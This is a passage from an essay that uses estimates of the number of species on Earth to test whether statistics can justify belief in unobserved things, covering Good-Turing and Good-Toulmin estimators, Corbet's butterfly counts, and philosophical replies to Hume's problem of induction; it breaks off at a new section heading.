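# Can statistics justify belief in things no one has observed? The number of species on Earth as a test case

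## What is claimed when scientists say most species are undiscovered

Biologists describe a species by publishing a name for it and an account of its features. They have described about 2.5 million species since Carl Linnaeus set up the modern naming system in the eighteenth century, according to the ecologist John Wiens in the University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*. Biologists generally think many more exist, but their estimates vary enormously. In *How many species are there on Earth?*, Wiens (2023) cites published totals from 2 million, fewer than have now been described, to 3 trillion. The most quoted total, about 8.7 million, comes from *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (Mora, Tittensor and colleagues, 2011). Wiens reckons that about 80 per cent of those species are hypothetical.

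The ecologist Robert May found it embarrassing that the number of species was so uncertain. In a 2010 article quoted in Our World in Data's *How many species are there?* (2022), he imagined an alien Starship Enterprise reaching Earth and guessed that its crew would first ask how many species live here. His best answer was 5 to 10 million species of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi but not bacteria), but he added that "we could defend numbers exceeding 100 million, or as low as 3 million". In *Why Worry about How Many Species and Their Loss?* (2011), May pointed out that the US Library of Congress could count 22,194,656 books in its collection on a given day, while nobody knew the number of plant and animal species to within a factor of ten. In *Q&A* (2012), he still thought the crew would be "shocked by our ignorance", though he had narrowed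 the plausible range to 3 to 8 million.

Every estimate May was willing to defend is larger than the roughly 1.5 million eukaryotic species that had been named when he wrote. He was certain that some species remained unnamed, but very unsure how many.

### Four claims

People who say that most species are undiscovered may mean any of these:

- (a) Some undiscovered species exist.
- (b) At least N species exist, where N is more than anyone has found.
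- (c) About N species exist.
- (d) This particular undiscovered species exists.

In *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026) pooled three collections of microgastrines, small wasps whose young feed inside caterpillars, from one conservation area in Costa Rica. The 21,669 specimens belonged to 1,414 species. From the overlap between the collections, the researchers calculated two quite different figures for the true number of species. The first was a lower bound of 2,394, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2,221 to 2,604. The true number is very unlikely to be below a lower bound, but it could be any distance above it. The second was a point estimate, or best guess, of 3,405, with an interval of 2,493 to 5,088. The lower bound is a claim of type (b) and the point estimate is a claim of type (c). Either one implies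 (a), since both exceed 1,414, but neither supports a claim of type (d). The lower bound implies that at least 980 wasp species are missing from all three collections, but nobody can say what colour any of them is or which caterpillar it attacks.

Further collecting also affects the claims differently. If the tally of wasps reached 2,500 species, it would prove that at least 2,394 exist. If it reached 6,000, it would refute the estimate of about 3,405 but not the lower bound. No new find can refute a lower bound because it sets no maximum, which also makes it less informative than an estimate. Refuting it would require showing that a complete search had found fewer species.

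Reports of the research often leave out this distinction. Colwell and colleagues put the number of insect species on Earth at "at least 14 to 20 million". Garcia de Jesús (2026) keeps the minimum in the headline *A whopping 14 million species of insects — or more — may roam Earth*. Scientific American's headline, *Earth is home to 20 million insect species*, turns a claim of type (b) into one of type (c) and uses the top of the range. The article gives the point estimate for wasps, about 3,400 species, but its figure for all insects in the area, about 333,000 species, is one that Colwell and colleagues derived from the lower bound. Readers cannot tell that the two numbers are of different kinds.

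### Unobserved, unobservable, undescribed

An undiscovered beetle is unobserved but not unobservable, since someone could catch it tomorrow. Philosophers of science reserve "unobservable" for things like electrons, which nobody could perceive under any conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives a rough test from Bas van Fraassen: a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it, were it present to us. According to van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, science aims only at theories that are right about observable things, and a scientist who accepts a theory need believe only that it is right about those things. Observable things include those that nobody has observed or ever will. A philosopher can therefore withhold belief in electrons because they are unobservable, without having the same reason to doubt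 undiscovered beetles.

Claims about unseen bacteria are less secure, because van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can observe without instruments. This affects the species totals in the trillions, which consist almost entirely of bacteria. Dellsén notes in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that a constructive empiricist may instead count as observable whatever reliable, widely available microscopes reveal.

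Dellsén also discusses manifestationalism, a stricter position on which scientific theories only have to fit what people have actually observed. The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected to it with a story about an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and who alone may dig the last unexplored patch of ground. If fitting the observed urns were all that mattered, the archaeologist would do best to destroy the patch. Similarly, a taxonomist could complete a forest's beetle list by burning down the part nobody had sampled. The story makes it hard to deny that science tries to be right about unobserved things, but it doesn't show that science succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen noted that the evidence to date fits two hypotheses equally well: that a theory is right about everything observable, and that it is right about everything observed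 so far.

"Undescribed" is different again, because a specimen of an undescribed species may already be in a collection, waiting for a name. *Croaking for haste* covers 896 frog species from Melanesia, Madagascar, Ecuador and India that biologists described between 2000 and 2023. On average, 11.3 years passed between the collection of the first specimen and the published description, and for about 40 per cent of the species the gap was between 10 and 125 years. Tropical insects may never be named. Colwell and colleagues report that most newly found species stay unnamed, and that specialists increasingly sort them by DNA barcode, a short standard stretch of DNA. Each cluster of similar barcodes gets an index number, called a BIN, in place of a species name. The Costa Rican conservation area has yielded more than 93,000 of these clusters.

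When Mora and colleagues write that 86 per cent of species "still await description", they include animals in museum drawers as well as animals that no one has ever caught. The specimens in drawers are direct evidence that their species exist. Only the uncollected species raise the problem of believing in what nobody has observed, because the evidence for them is a statistical pattern in observations of other things, such as the number of wasp species that turned up only once.

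That problem is a case of an older one. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any step from observed things to unobserved ones, and Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out his argument as a dilemma. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so in the past. This expectation rests on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from habit, not reason. Some philosophers reply that a justification need only show the conclusion to be probable, and that reasoning alone can show this. Whether or not the reply works, Hume's argument applies equally to tomorrow's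 bread and to unseen beetles. Someone who expects the bread to nourish them but doubts that the beetles exist therefore needs a further reason, specific to species.

### Ten beetles

A sample of ten beetles can illustrate the few technical terms that the statistical arguments need. Suppose a collector catches beetles in a meadow one at a time and at random, notes the species of each and releases it. The beetles are, in order: black, black, green, black, red, black, striped, black, green, spotted. Each colour or pattern is a separate species, so the collector has seen five. The species richness of the meadow is the total number of species in it, including any the collector has not seen, so it is at least five. The red, striped and spotted species are singletons, meaning each appears once in the sample. The green species appears twice, so it is a doubleton.

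The running total of species after each catch is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. A graph of such a total against sampling effort or calendar years is called a discovery curve. When a curve levels off, few species may remain to be found. *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* reports a curve of this shape for 585 species that live only at hot springs on the sea floor. The curve for animals in Europe, the most thoroughly studied continent, has the opposite shape. According to *New Species in the Old World*, it was still getting steeper after 250 years of work and 125,854 species. The paper concludes that the list was far from complete but that the data "did not even permit an estimate" of the total, so it makes claim (a) without claim (c).

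The collector cannot know this, but the meadow holds 1,000 beetles, and 200 of them belong to species outside the five. The missing mass, the share of all individuals that belong to unseen species, is therefore 0.2, which is also the chance that the next beetle caught is of a new species. Even a collector who knew the missing mass exactly would not know the number of species, because the 200 beetles could all belong to one new species, making the richness six, or to 200 different ones, making it 205.

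Singletons matter because they were nearly missed. If the collector had stopped one beetle earlier, the spotted species would still be unseen. Colwell and colleagues credit the mathematician Alan Turing with discovering that the rarest classes in a sample can be used to estimate the classes missing from it. Even among more than 21,000 wasp specimens, 403 of their 1,414 species (29 per cent) were singletons, which they take as a clear sign that many more species remain uncaught. But a singleton can also be a mistake, such as a misidentified insect or a misread piece of DNA. Wiens describes a survey of fungal DNA in which researchers kept 1.1 million probable species and set aside another 9.5 million candidates, each based on a single sequence.

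### What counts as one species

In the meadow, the beetles could be sorted into species by colour. Real organisms are harder to sort, and the count depends on how a species is defined. Our World in Data gives the example of the red-bellied pitta, which a BirdLife International review split into twelve species, adding eleven to the world's total although no new birds had been found. Genetic work that Wiens cites suggests that each insect species identified by appearance may be, on average, 3.1 species that only DNA can tell apart, which would raise a total of about 6 million insect species to about 20 million. Some of those extra "undiscovered" species would be animals that collectors have already pinned and labelled under another name. Wiens warns that the average may be too high, partly because large barcoding surveys have found fewer such hidden species than studies of single species have.

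Definitions of a species also differ between branches of biology. Bacteriologists allow much more genetic variation within one species than zoologists do, and Mora and colleagues caution against treating the parts of their combined total as alike. Barcode clusters also only approximate species. In eight test datasets that Colwell and colleagues cite, the clusters matched species taxonomists had already recognised 89.2 per cent of the time, although the total counts agreed very closely.

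Even the number of known species is partly an estimate. The Catalogue of Life, an international checklist, held 2,484,225 species in its extended release of May 2026 and 2,250,638 in its more strictly vetted June release. Global Names' *Catalogue of Life*, an index entry for the project, puts the checklist's coverage at just over 80 per cent of all known species. Synonyms, which arise when two biologists unknowingly name the same species, can make the count too high. A 2013 estimate cited by Our World in Data put them at about a fifth of all described species. These uncertainties barely weaken claim (a), but a figure for (b) or (c) has no definite meaning until someone defines N.

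There are four competing views about what justifies such claims. The first is that the rate at which biologists keep finding new species is good evidence that others remain. The second is that a large enough sample, drawn in the right way, supports conclusions about what lies outside it, including roughly how many species it missed. The third is that statistics can support a lower bound on the number of species but not an estimate of the total, because any number of very rare species could exist without affecting the sample. The fourth is that nobody should believe a thing exists until someone has observed it or some direct trace of it, however suggestive the statistics are.

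## The case that discovery rates reveal unseen species

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, collected butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He tabulated how many species he had caught once, how many twice, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would see in another two years of collecting. The statistician Bradley Efron told this story in a Stanford University brochure quoted in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015). As Efron remarked, the question looks impossible, because it concerns the species Corbet caught zero times and the table has no column for them. People who treat discovery rates as evidence of unseen species think they can answer it using the other columns.

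Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943) published the counts in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*:

| Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 9 | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| 2 | 74 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 44 | 11 | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 29 | 13 | 6 | 21 | 11 |
| 6 | 22 | 14 | 12 | 22 | 5 |
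| 7 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 9 | 24 | 3 |

These columns add up to 501 species. Corbet caught another 119 species more than 24 times each, which makes 620 in all. He caught 9,031 butterflies in total, according to *corbet*, the documentation for a copy of the data in the statistical software R. He saw more than he caught, because once he had 24 specimens of a species, he stopped collecting every one he found.

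### Why rare catches point to missed species

The rest of the table makes it unlikely that the 118 singletons were fairly common butterflies that happened to avoid Corbet's net. A sceptic who accepted the table could offer that explanation to deny that he had missed anything.

Suppose butterflies enter the net independently and at random. The number caught of any one species then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events. If a collector would catch λ on average, the probability of catching exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. For a species with λ = 5, the chance of catching exactly one is 3.4 per cent and the chance of catching exactly five is 17.5 per cent. If the singletons were species like that, species caught five times would outnumber them about five to one. Corbet had 118 singletons and only 29 species caught five times, so most of his singletons must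 have been species that were rare in his traps.

A collector is about as likely to miss a rare species as to catch it exactly once, or more likely. At λ = 1, both chances are 37 per cent. At λ = 0.5, the collector is twice as likely to miss the species as to catch it once. A collector would therefore need extraordinary luck to catch 118 such species once each without missing any others.

### The chance that the next specimen is new

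The mathematician I. J. Good made this reasoning precise in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). He showed that the missing mass is approximately the number of singletons divided by the number of specimens. This is now called the Good-Turing estimate, because Good credited the formula to Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him several years earlier. For Corbet, it gives a chance of 118/9,031, or 1.3 per cent, that the next butterfly he collected would belong to a new species. The chance for the next butterfly he saw was somewhat lower, since he had left many common ones uncollected.

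The derivation has three steps. Let p be a given species' share of the population, and let the collector draw n specimens independently.

1. The chance that all n draws miss the species is (1 − p)^n. If they do, the species adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass after n draws is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all species.
2. The chance that the species turns up exactly once is n × p(1 − p)^(n−1), because the single catch could come at any of n positions and the other n − 1 draws must all miss. The expected number of singletons is the sum of these terms.
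3. Dividing the expected number of singletons by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

When n is large, the missing mass is nearly the same after n − 1 draws as after n. The collector can estimate it by counting the singletons, without knowing any of the shares or how many species the sum covers.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, reach the same formula by leaving out one specimen at a time. We can set aside each of the ten meadow beetles in turn and check whether its species appears among the other nine. The black and green beetles all have matches, but the red, striped and spotted ones do not. Each of those three would have been new to a collector who already had the other nine. Since the draws are independent and come from the same population, each of the ten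 was equally likely to come last, so 3/10 is a fair estimate of the chance that one more beetle is new. The true chance in the meadow was 0.2.

The argument also addresses the philosophical puzzle of how anyone can give a probability to meeting a kind of thing nobody has thought of. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes two sorts of induction. When all possible outcomes are known in advance, the theory uses sequences of outcomes whose order makes no difference. When they are not, it uses partitions, which record only which observations match one another. The leave-one-out argument needs only a partition. The collector has to notice that the spotted beetle matches none of the others, but doesn't need a list of the species it might have been.

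How far off can the estimate be? Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true missing mass is at most 5/(n − 2). This holds for every population, including one with infinitely many species. They note that Herbert Robbins had already proved a tighter bound of 1/n, and had shown that for large samples no bound valid for all populations can go below about 0.6/n. (Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, describe his estimator as essentially the same as Good's.)

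These bounds apply to the missing mass, the chance that the next specimen is new given the collector's actual sample, and not to the number of unseen species. They limit the absolute error, which can be large compared with a small missing mass. For Corbet's 9,031 butterflies, the estimated missing mass is only 1.3 per cent, while Robbins's bound allows a typical error of about 1.05 percentage points and the newer bound allows 2.4. These guarantees alone don't rule out a missing mass close to zero.

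But the guarantees have to cover the worst possible population, and the usual error is much smaller. Good analysed 15,609 moths from a light trap at Rothamsted, an English research station, where 35 species were caught only once. He put the missing mass at 0.22 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, or perhaps 0.05. He also applied the formula to a sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers, which contained 6,001 different words. A foreigner who learned all 6,001 would still not know about 6.7 per cent of the words they read.

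Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) asked when the estimate does better than a guess made without looking at the data. They found that it works particularly well for populations with many rare types, such as the words of a language. Tropical insects seem to be like this too, judging by the many singletons among the Costa Rican wasps.

### How many new species a second trip would find

Corbet had asked for a number of species, but a missing mass of 1.3 per cent could be spread over few species or many. *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* (Good and Toulmin, 1956) introduced a way to forecast the number. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) gives a short derivation.

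Let t be the length of the second trip divided by the length of the first, and let λ again be the average catch of a species on the first trip. The species counts as new on the second trip if the first trip misses it and the second catches it at least once. The probability of this is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

The part in brackets can be written as an infinite series, λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − … . Multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives t^k × e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, with alternating signs. Apart from the factor t^k, this is the probability of catching the species exactly k times on the first trip. Adding up over all species turns these probabilities into the expected number of species caught k times, and the collector has already counted those. If n₁ is the number of singletons, n₂ the number of doubletons and so on, the forecast is

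n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − n₄t⁴ + …

The alternating signs correct for double counting. By the Good-Turing estimate, a second trip of equal length should bring Corbet about 118 specimens of species he missed the first time. Some of those specimens will belong to the same species, so 118 overstates the number of new species. Subtracting the 74 doubletons corrects for pairs of specimens from one species, but subtracts too much when three specimens belong to one species. Adding back the 44 species caught three times corrects for that, and so on down the table.

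With t = 1, the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 and so on, which comes to 75. Efron's version of the table stops at 15 catches and the original goes to 24, but both give 75. The sum should also include the 119 more common species. At such high counts, odd and even numbers of specimens are about equally likely, so the pluses and minuses should nearly cancel, typically changing the total by about 11 in either direction.

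The forecast requires no assumption about how abundances are distributed. According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022), it reduces to the Good-Turing estimate when the second trip yields a single specimen.

Fisher and colleagues had instead fitted a curve called the logarithmic series, on which doubling a large sample always adds the same number of species, about 94 for the Malayan butterflies. The curve predicted that 135 species would be caught only once, but Corbet had 118 such species.

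Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows that the choice of formula is limited for short forecasts. First, if two expeditions visit places that have no species in common, the sum of their separate forecasts should equal the forecast from their combined counts. Second, the forecast should depend only on the counts and on t, not on the absolute length of the trips. Eriksson proves that, for a second trip no longer than the first, only the Good-Toulmin formula meets both requirements and has a worst-case error that grows more slowly than the error from always predicting zero. Its worst-case mean squared error is also at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve.

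Eriksson also solves the open problem of putting a margin of error on the forecast. For a second trip of equal length, the variance of the error is approximately the number of species seen plus the number forecast. For Corbet's data that is 620 + 75 = 695, which gives a standard deviation of about 26 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 23 to 127 new species. The interval is wide, but zero lies well outside it.

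Larger samples give better predictions. Efron and Thisted treated each distinct word in Shakespeare's vocabulary as a species. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 distinct words, 14,376 of which appear only once. The formula predicts that an equal amount of newly discovered Shakespeare would contain 11,430 words that do not appear in the known works, with a standard deviation of 178.

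### Why the forecast fails beyond a doubling

If Corbet had planned to return for four years instead of two, t would be 2. The formula would then multiply the number of singletons by 2, the number of doubletons by 4, and the number of species caught 24 times by 16,777,216. With the counts in his table, it would predict about minus 29 million new species.

Good and Toulmin warned that once the total effort exceeds twice the original, the variance usually becomes so large that the estimate is useless without modification. The formula is still right on average, because its errors would cancel over many repetitions of the first trip, but Corbet made only one. Catching one more butterfly, so that a species is counted 24 times instead of 23, changes the forecast by 2 species at t = 1 but by about 25 million at t = 2. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the failure to this sensitivity, since leaving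 out one specimen barely affects the Good-Turing estimate but can drastically change a long-range forecast.

Orlitsky and colleagues limit the influence of the later terms by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. They show that a fixed cut-off doesn't work, because for some populations the last term kept dominates the sum. But the resulting error tends to switch between positive and negative as the cut-off moves, so averaging cancels much of it. In practice, this means multiplying each term by the probability that the cut-off comes at that term or later, which shrinks the huge weights on common species.

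Good and Toulmin had already suggested a technique for making such series converge, and Efron and Thisted showed that it is equivalent to an average of this kind. In their example, with ten times as much new text, it reduces the weight on words seen nine times from a billion to 0.42. With the settings that Orlitsky and colleagues derive for this method, Corbet's table gives a sensible estimate of about 136 new species in four more years. But the margin of error is about 100 either way by Eriksson's variance formula, and it does not include the bias that smoothing introduces.

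The bias becomes serious as the forecast lengthens. Eriksson simulated drawing about 1,000 words at random from *Hamlet* and forecasting how many new words the next 5,000 would add. Intervals around a smoothed Good-Toulmin forecast should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time, but did so only 15 per cent. Intervals around Eriksson's new estimator, designed to minimise the worst-case error, did so 95.5 per cent of the time.

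Even the best method can forecast only a limited distance ahead. Orlitsky and colleagues measure a forecast's error as the mean squared error after dividing by the number of new specimens. They prove that the error of their smoothed forecasts is at most about n^(−1/t), and that no method can do better than n^(−c/t) for some fixed number c. For a given value of n^(−1/t), t grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so squaring the sample only doubles t. Leaving constants aside, if 10,000 specimens support a forecast to t = 2, a forecast to t = 4 with the same accuracy takes 100 million specimens. This standard of accuracy is also lenient. An error of 10 per cent of the new specimens would be about 1,800 species for Corbet's four-year trip, far more than the whole forecast.

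No cleverer formula can remove this limit. Species rare enough to appear mainly in the later part of a long second trip leave almost no trace in the first, so populations with very different numbers of them can produce nearly the same table. Efron and Thisted calculated the smallest and largest forecasts that fitted Shakespeare's word counts to within about one standard deviation:

| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
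|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |

The smallest forecast almost stops rising after a tenfold increase, while the largest keeps rising. The view that statistics can support only a minimum estimate starts from this difference.

Anyone who wants a single figure far ahead has to assume something about the rarest species. Eriksson, like earlier authors, assumes a power law: the number of species whose share of the population exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1. If Corbet had seen S species, the forecast is then S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), and the proportion of singletons among the species seen is a good estimate of α. For Corbet that proportion is 118/620, or 0.19. His data then give these forecasts of new species under the different methods:

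| Further effort, as a multiple of the first trip | Good-Toulmin (smoothed beyond 1) | Fisher's logarithmic series | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 94 | 87 |
| 2 | 136 | 148 | 144 |
| 10 | no reliable forecast | 324 | 359 |
| 100 | no reliable forecast | 623 | 872 |

The methods roughly agree for the next few years of trapping, but at a hundred times the effort, the power law gives 249 more species than Fisher's curve.

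A good fit to the existing data doesn't show which curve to trust. Fisher's curve fits both Corbet's table and the Rothamsted moth counts well, but Good found that it puts a standard measure of how unequal the moths' abundances are at about 0.024, when the data give 0.039. Efron and Thisted fitted a more general version of the curve to Shakespeare's word counts. The fit was extremely close, but the curve implied an infinite vocabulary, and they wrote that "the data agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail".

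### What the sampling has to be like

C. B. Williams, who ran the Rothamsted moth trap, used Fisher's curve to calculate that catching all 681 British species in the families he was studying would take nearly half a million years. The curve is doubtful, and the calculation also depends on the trap drawing from the same moth population for all that time. Short forecasts depend on the same condition over a shorter period. Efron and Thisted call it crucial that the period already observed is typical of the period to come. They would not expect their forecast to hold if the newly discovered Shakespeare turned out to be business letters.

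The moth data show how quickly a population can change. In four years the trap caught 15,609 moths of 240 species. Williams estimated that the same number caught in one year would have included only about 226 species. The difference was much larger for capsids, a family of plant bugs, with 57 species over four years compared with an expected 36 in one. Place matters as well. In the autumn of 1933 Williams ran a second trap about 400 yards away, on a roof overlooking gardens. It caught 58 species of noctuid moths, while the trap in the fields caught 40. The roof trap caught twice as many individuals, but they were also more diverse by a measure that allows for sample size.

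Corbet's forecast of 75 new species therefore assumes he would return to the same places, in the same seasons, with the same methods. He would probably have found more if he had gone somewhere new. Such a change can make the forecast number badly wrong without casting doubt on the existence of unseen species.

Independence is harder to satisfy, because butterflies of different species that like the same conditions turn up together. Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, instead of each butterfly, as one independent draw. The Good-Toulmin forecast is then still right on average, but the upper bound on its mean squared error grows with the square of the largest number of species that one catch can contain. If all the animals lived in a single cave, the collector would find either every species or none, and no forecast would be possible.

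As a rule of thumb, statisticians can ignore clustering if the number of pairs of species that first appeared in the same catch is small compared with the number of species found. Otherwise, no one has yet found a satisfactory way to calculate the margin of error. Corbet's interval of 23 to 127 assumes that the butterflies were caught independently of one another, so it is probably too narrow.

The order of observations can show that they are not random draws. Eriksson tested several methods on a record of messages from an online social network, treating each participant as a "species". Methods that did well when the messages were shuffled did not do well when they were in their true order, which strongly suggests that the record was nothing like a series of random draws. Eriksson proposes checking any dataset by using its early part to forecast the rest, then comparing the forecast with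 the actual observations. Records of species descriptions need the same check because taxonomists deliberately look for new species.

The method also depends on correct identification. If a misidentified butterfly is recorded as a separate species, it adds one singleton and so raises the forecast for an equal second trip by one. Corbet's forecast would fall to zero only if about 75 of his 118 singletons were such mistakes, although far fewer would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

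### Which claims the method supports

Given these conditions, Corbet's table is strong evidence for claim (a), that some undiscovered species exist. It also supports a modest version of claim (b). Any species that a return trip would find must already be in the places where he trapped, so adding the interval's lower bound, 23, to the 620 species he had caught gives at least 643 species there. This falls far short of showing that most species were undiscovered.

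The method doesn't estimate the total, which claim (c) requires. Eriksson separates the question "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?", and the Good-Toulmin formula answers only the second. It doesn't support claim (d) either, because the forecast of 75 depends only on how many species Corbet caught once, twice and so on. The forecast would be the same if Malaya's butterflies had had different colours.

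## The case that a large sample speaks for what lies outside it

Corbet could forecast his next trip only by assuming it would be like the last one. Some philosophers think a large sample supports much wider conclusions, because almost every large sample resembles the whole population it came from. The philosopher Donald Williams (not the entomologist who ran the Rothamsted moth trap) made this argument in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove developed it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Both offered it as an answer to Hume, claiming only that such conclusions are probable.

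### From most samples to this one

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, set out the argument and defend it. It has four steps:

1. A barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red. Someone who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 99 per cent confident that the next ball out will be red. Logicians call this inference the proportional syllogism.
2. Nearly all the large samples that anyone could take from a population have roughly the same make-up as the population. This is a mathematical theorem, and it holds whatever the make-up is.
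3. Taking a sample is therefore like drawing from a barrel that contains every possible sample, nearly all of them representative. By step 1, the sample in hand is probably representative.
4. Resemblance works in both directions. If 95 per cent of the ravens in a representative sample are black, then about 95 per cent of all ravens are black.

The second step is easy to check. Suppose a share p of the population has some feature, and someone makes n random draws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Lemmata*, the share in the sample has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, where it is 0.91 percentage points for 3,000 draws. About 99.9 per cent of samples then fall within 3 percentage points, or 3.3 standard deviations, of the true share. For other values of p, samples cluster more tightly. The size of the population doesn't appear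 in the formula, so 3,000 draws are as informative about a billion insects as about a million.

Stove used more cautious figures. As *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* explains, he considered samples of 250,000 and relied on at least 99 per cent of them coming within one percentage point of the truth. Chebyshev's inequality, a crude bound that holds for any distribution, gives exactly that figure, but the actual proportion of such samples is far closer to 100 per cent.

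### Whether the sample has to be random

Several critics objected that the third step works only if every possible sample was equally likely to come up. Marcus Giaquinto, reviewing Stove's book in 1987, imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places, are hard to spot and look like other birds. Observers would then see mostly black ravens, so their sample would probably mislead them, even though most possible samples would not.

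Campbell and Franklin reply that we need only have no reason to think a sample unrepresentative; we don't have to know that it is random. Someone who reaches into the barrel and feels for the ball numbered 85 is not choosing at random, since they would pick the same ball every time. But unless they have reason to think that number 85 is the odd one out, they should still expect it to be red. The possibility of white ravens in remote places shows only that the conclusion is uncertain, which Williams never denied.

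Campbell and Franklin also argue that their critics rely on the same kind of inference. A critic who trusts a random sample does so because most random samples are representative. If that premise supports a conclusion about one sample, they see no reason why "most large samples are representative" should not do so too. However, *Two Lemmata* points out that the proof of the proportional syllogism assumes symmetrical probabilities, which treat all the individuals alike. A randomising device gives a physical reason for that assumption, whereas someone who knows nothing about how the sample arose merely lacks a reason to assume otherwise.

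Biologists usually do have reasons to distrust a sample of species. Another critic, Bipin Indurkhya, described a sealed room containing a million black and white balls. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, takes it back and passes out another. After 3,000 balls, 95 per cent have been black, but the person could have been using the same two balls throughout. Campbell and Franklin answer that such an odd arrangement is a reason to distrust the sample. Light traps are less odd but have a similar defect, because they catch only insects that are active at night and fly towards light. Campbell and Franklin accept that most failed generalisations from nearby cases have involved animals or people, as when Europeans assumed that all swans were white. They recommend spreading a sample across the groups that are likely to differ, as opinion pollsters do.

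Campbell and Franklin allow a generalisation about a feature only when the sampling method can pick up cases that lack it. This rule also blocks the argument that someone has observed nearly every species on Earth. The 2.5 million or so described species are a very large sample, and someone has observed every one of them, so a careless application of Williams's reasoning would lead to that conclusion. But a list of described species could not have included an unobserved one.

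### What "probably" means

Henderson finds the last step of the argument more troubling than the lack of randomness, and follows Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher in distinguishing two meanings of "highly probable." The theorem shows that the statement "this sample resembles its population" is usually right over many samples, but not that it is always credible once someone has seen what a particular sample contains.

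Suppose a warehouse holds a million large barrels. Half the balls are red in every barrel except one, where 54 per cent are. Someone picks a barrel at random, draws 3,000 balls and finds that 53.5 per cent are red. Before the draw, there was a 99.9 per cent chance that the sample would come within 3 percentage points of the barrel's true share. The exceptional barrel is about 1,350 times as likely as any one ordinary barrel to give this result, but there are 999,999 ordinary barrels, so the sample almost certainly came from one of them. Given this result, the chance that the sample is off by 3.5 points is therefore about 99.9 per cent.

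Campbell and Franklin could say that knowing the contents of the warehouse is a reason to distrust this sample. But someone who knew nothing about the other barrels could not tell whether 53.5 per cent was a suspicious result. Working out how probable a population is, given a sample, requires a prior probability, meaning how probable that population was before anyone saw the sample. Henderson concludes that the argument still needs one.

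The same distinction divides statisticians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), classical statisticians attach probabilities only to the possible results of a procedure, while Bayesians, who start from prior probabilities, also attach them to hypotheses. Corbet's interval of 23 to 127 new species is classical, so its 95 per cent is how often such intervals contain the right number.

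In most practical cases, the objection makes little difference to conclusions about proportions. Someone who began by treating every share as equally likely would also become about 99.9 per cent sure that the true share was within 3 points of the sample's. Only very lopsided prior probabilities, like those in the warehouse, can outweigh 3,000 draws. Prior probabilities matter much more when the question is whether there are any exceptions.

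### Norton's appeal to local facts

The philosopher John Norton rejects the search for a general rule of induction. In his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject determine which inferences about it are good. *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2022) argues that "some As are B, so all As are B" fails as a general pattern. Marie Curie could describe the crystals of radium chloride in general after preparing a tiny amount, because chemists already knew that samples of one compound tend to crystallise in the same form. But a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far can't conclude that they will be under 40 on the next.

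A single beetle is enough to show that its species has six legs, but not what the species' average weight is, because biologists know that leg number hardly varies within a species and that weight does. On Norton's view, an estimate of how many species a trap missed would likewise depend on facts about the insects and the trap, such as whether the insects arrive independently of one another.

One worry is that those facts were themselves learned by induction. Chemists learned about crystals through inductions that must have relied on other facts, and so on. Norton thinks this regress ends harmlessly, while others think it leaves Hume's problem in place. Henderson also reports doubts that the theory can do without general rules altogether. Norton (2026) still holds that background facts are what warrant inductive inferences. Even if the theory doesn't answer Hume, it is useful for estimating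 species numbers because it directs attention to the conditions that a forecast depends on. Campbell and Franklin would check many of the same conditions, but they would trust the sample by default, while Norton would want a fact that supports trusting it.

### Why proportions don't reveal the number of kinds

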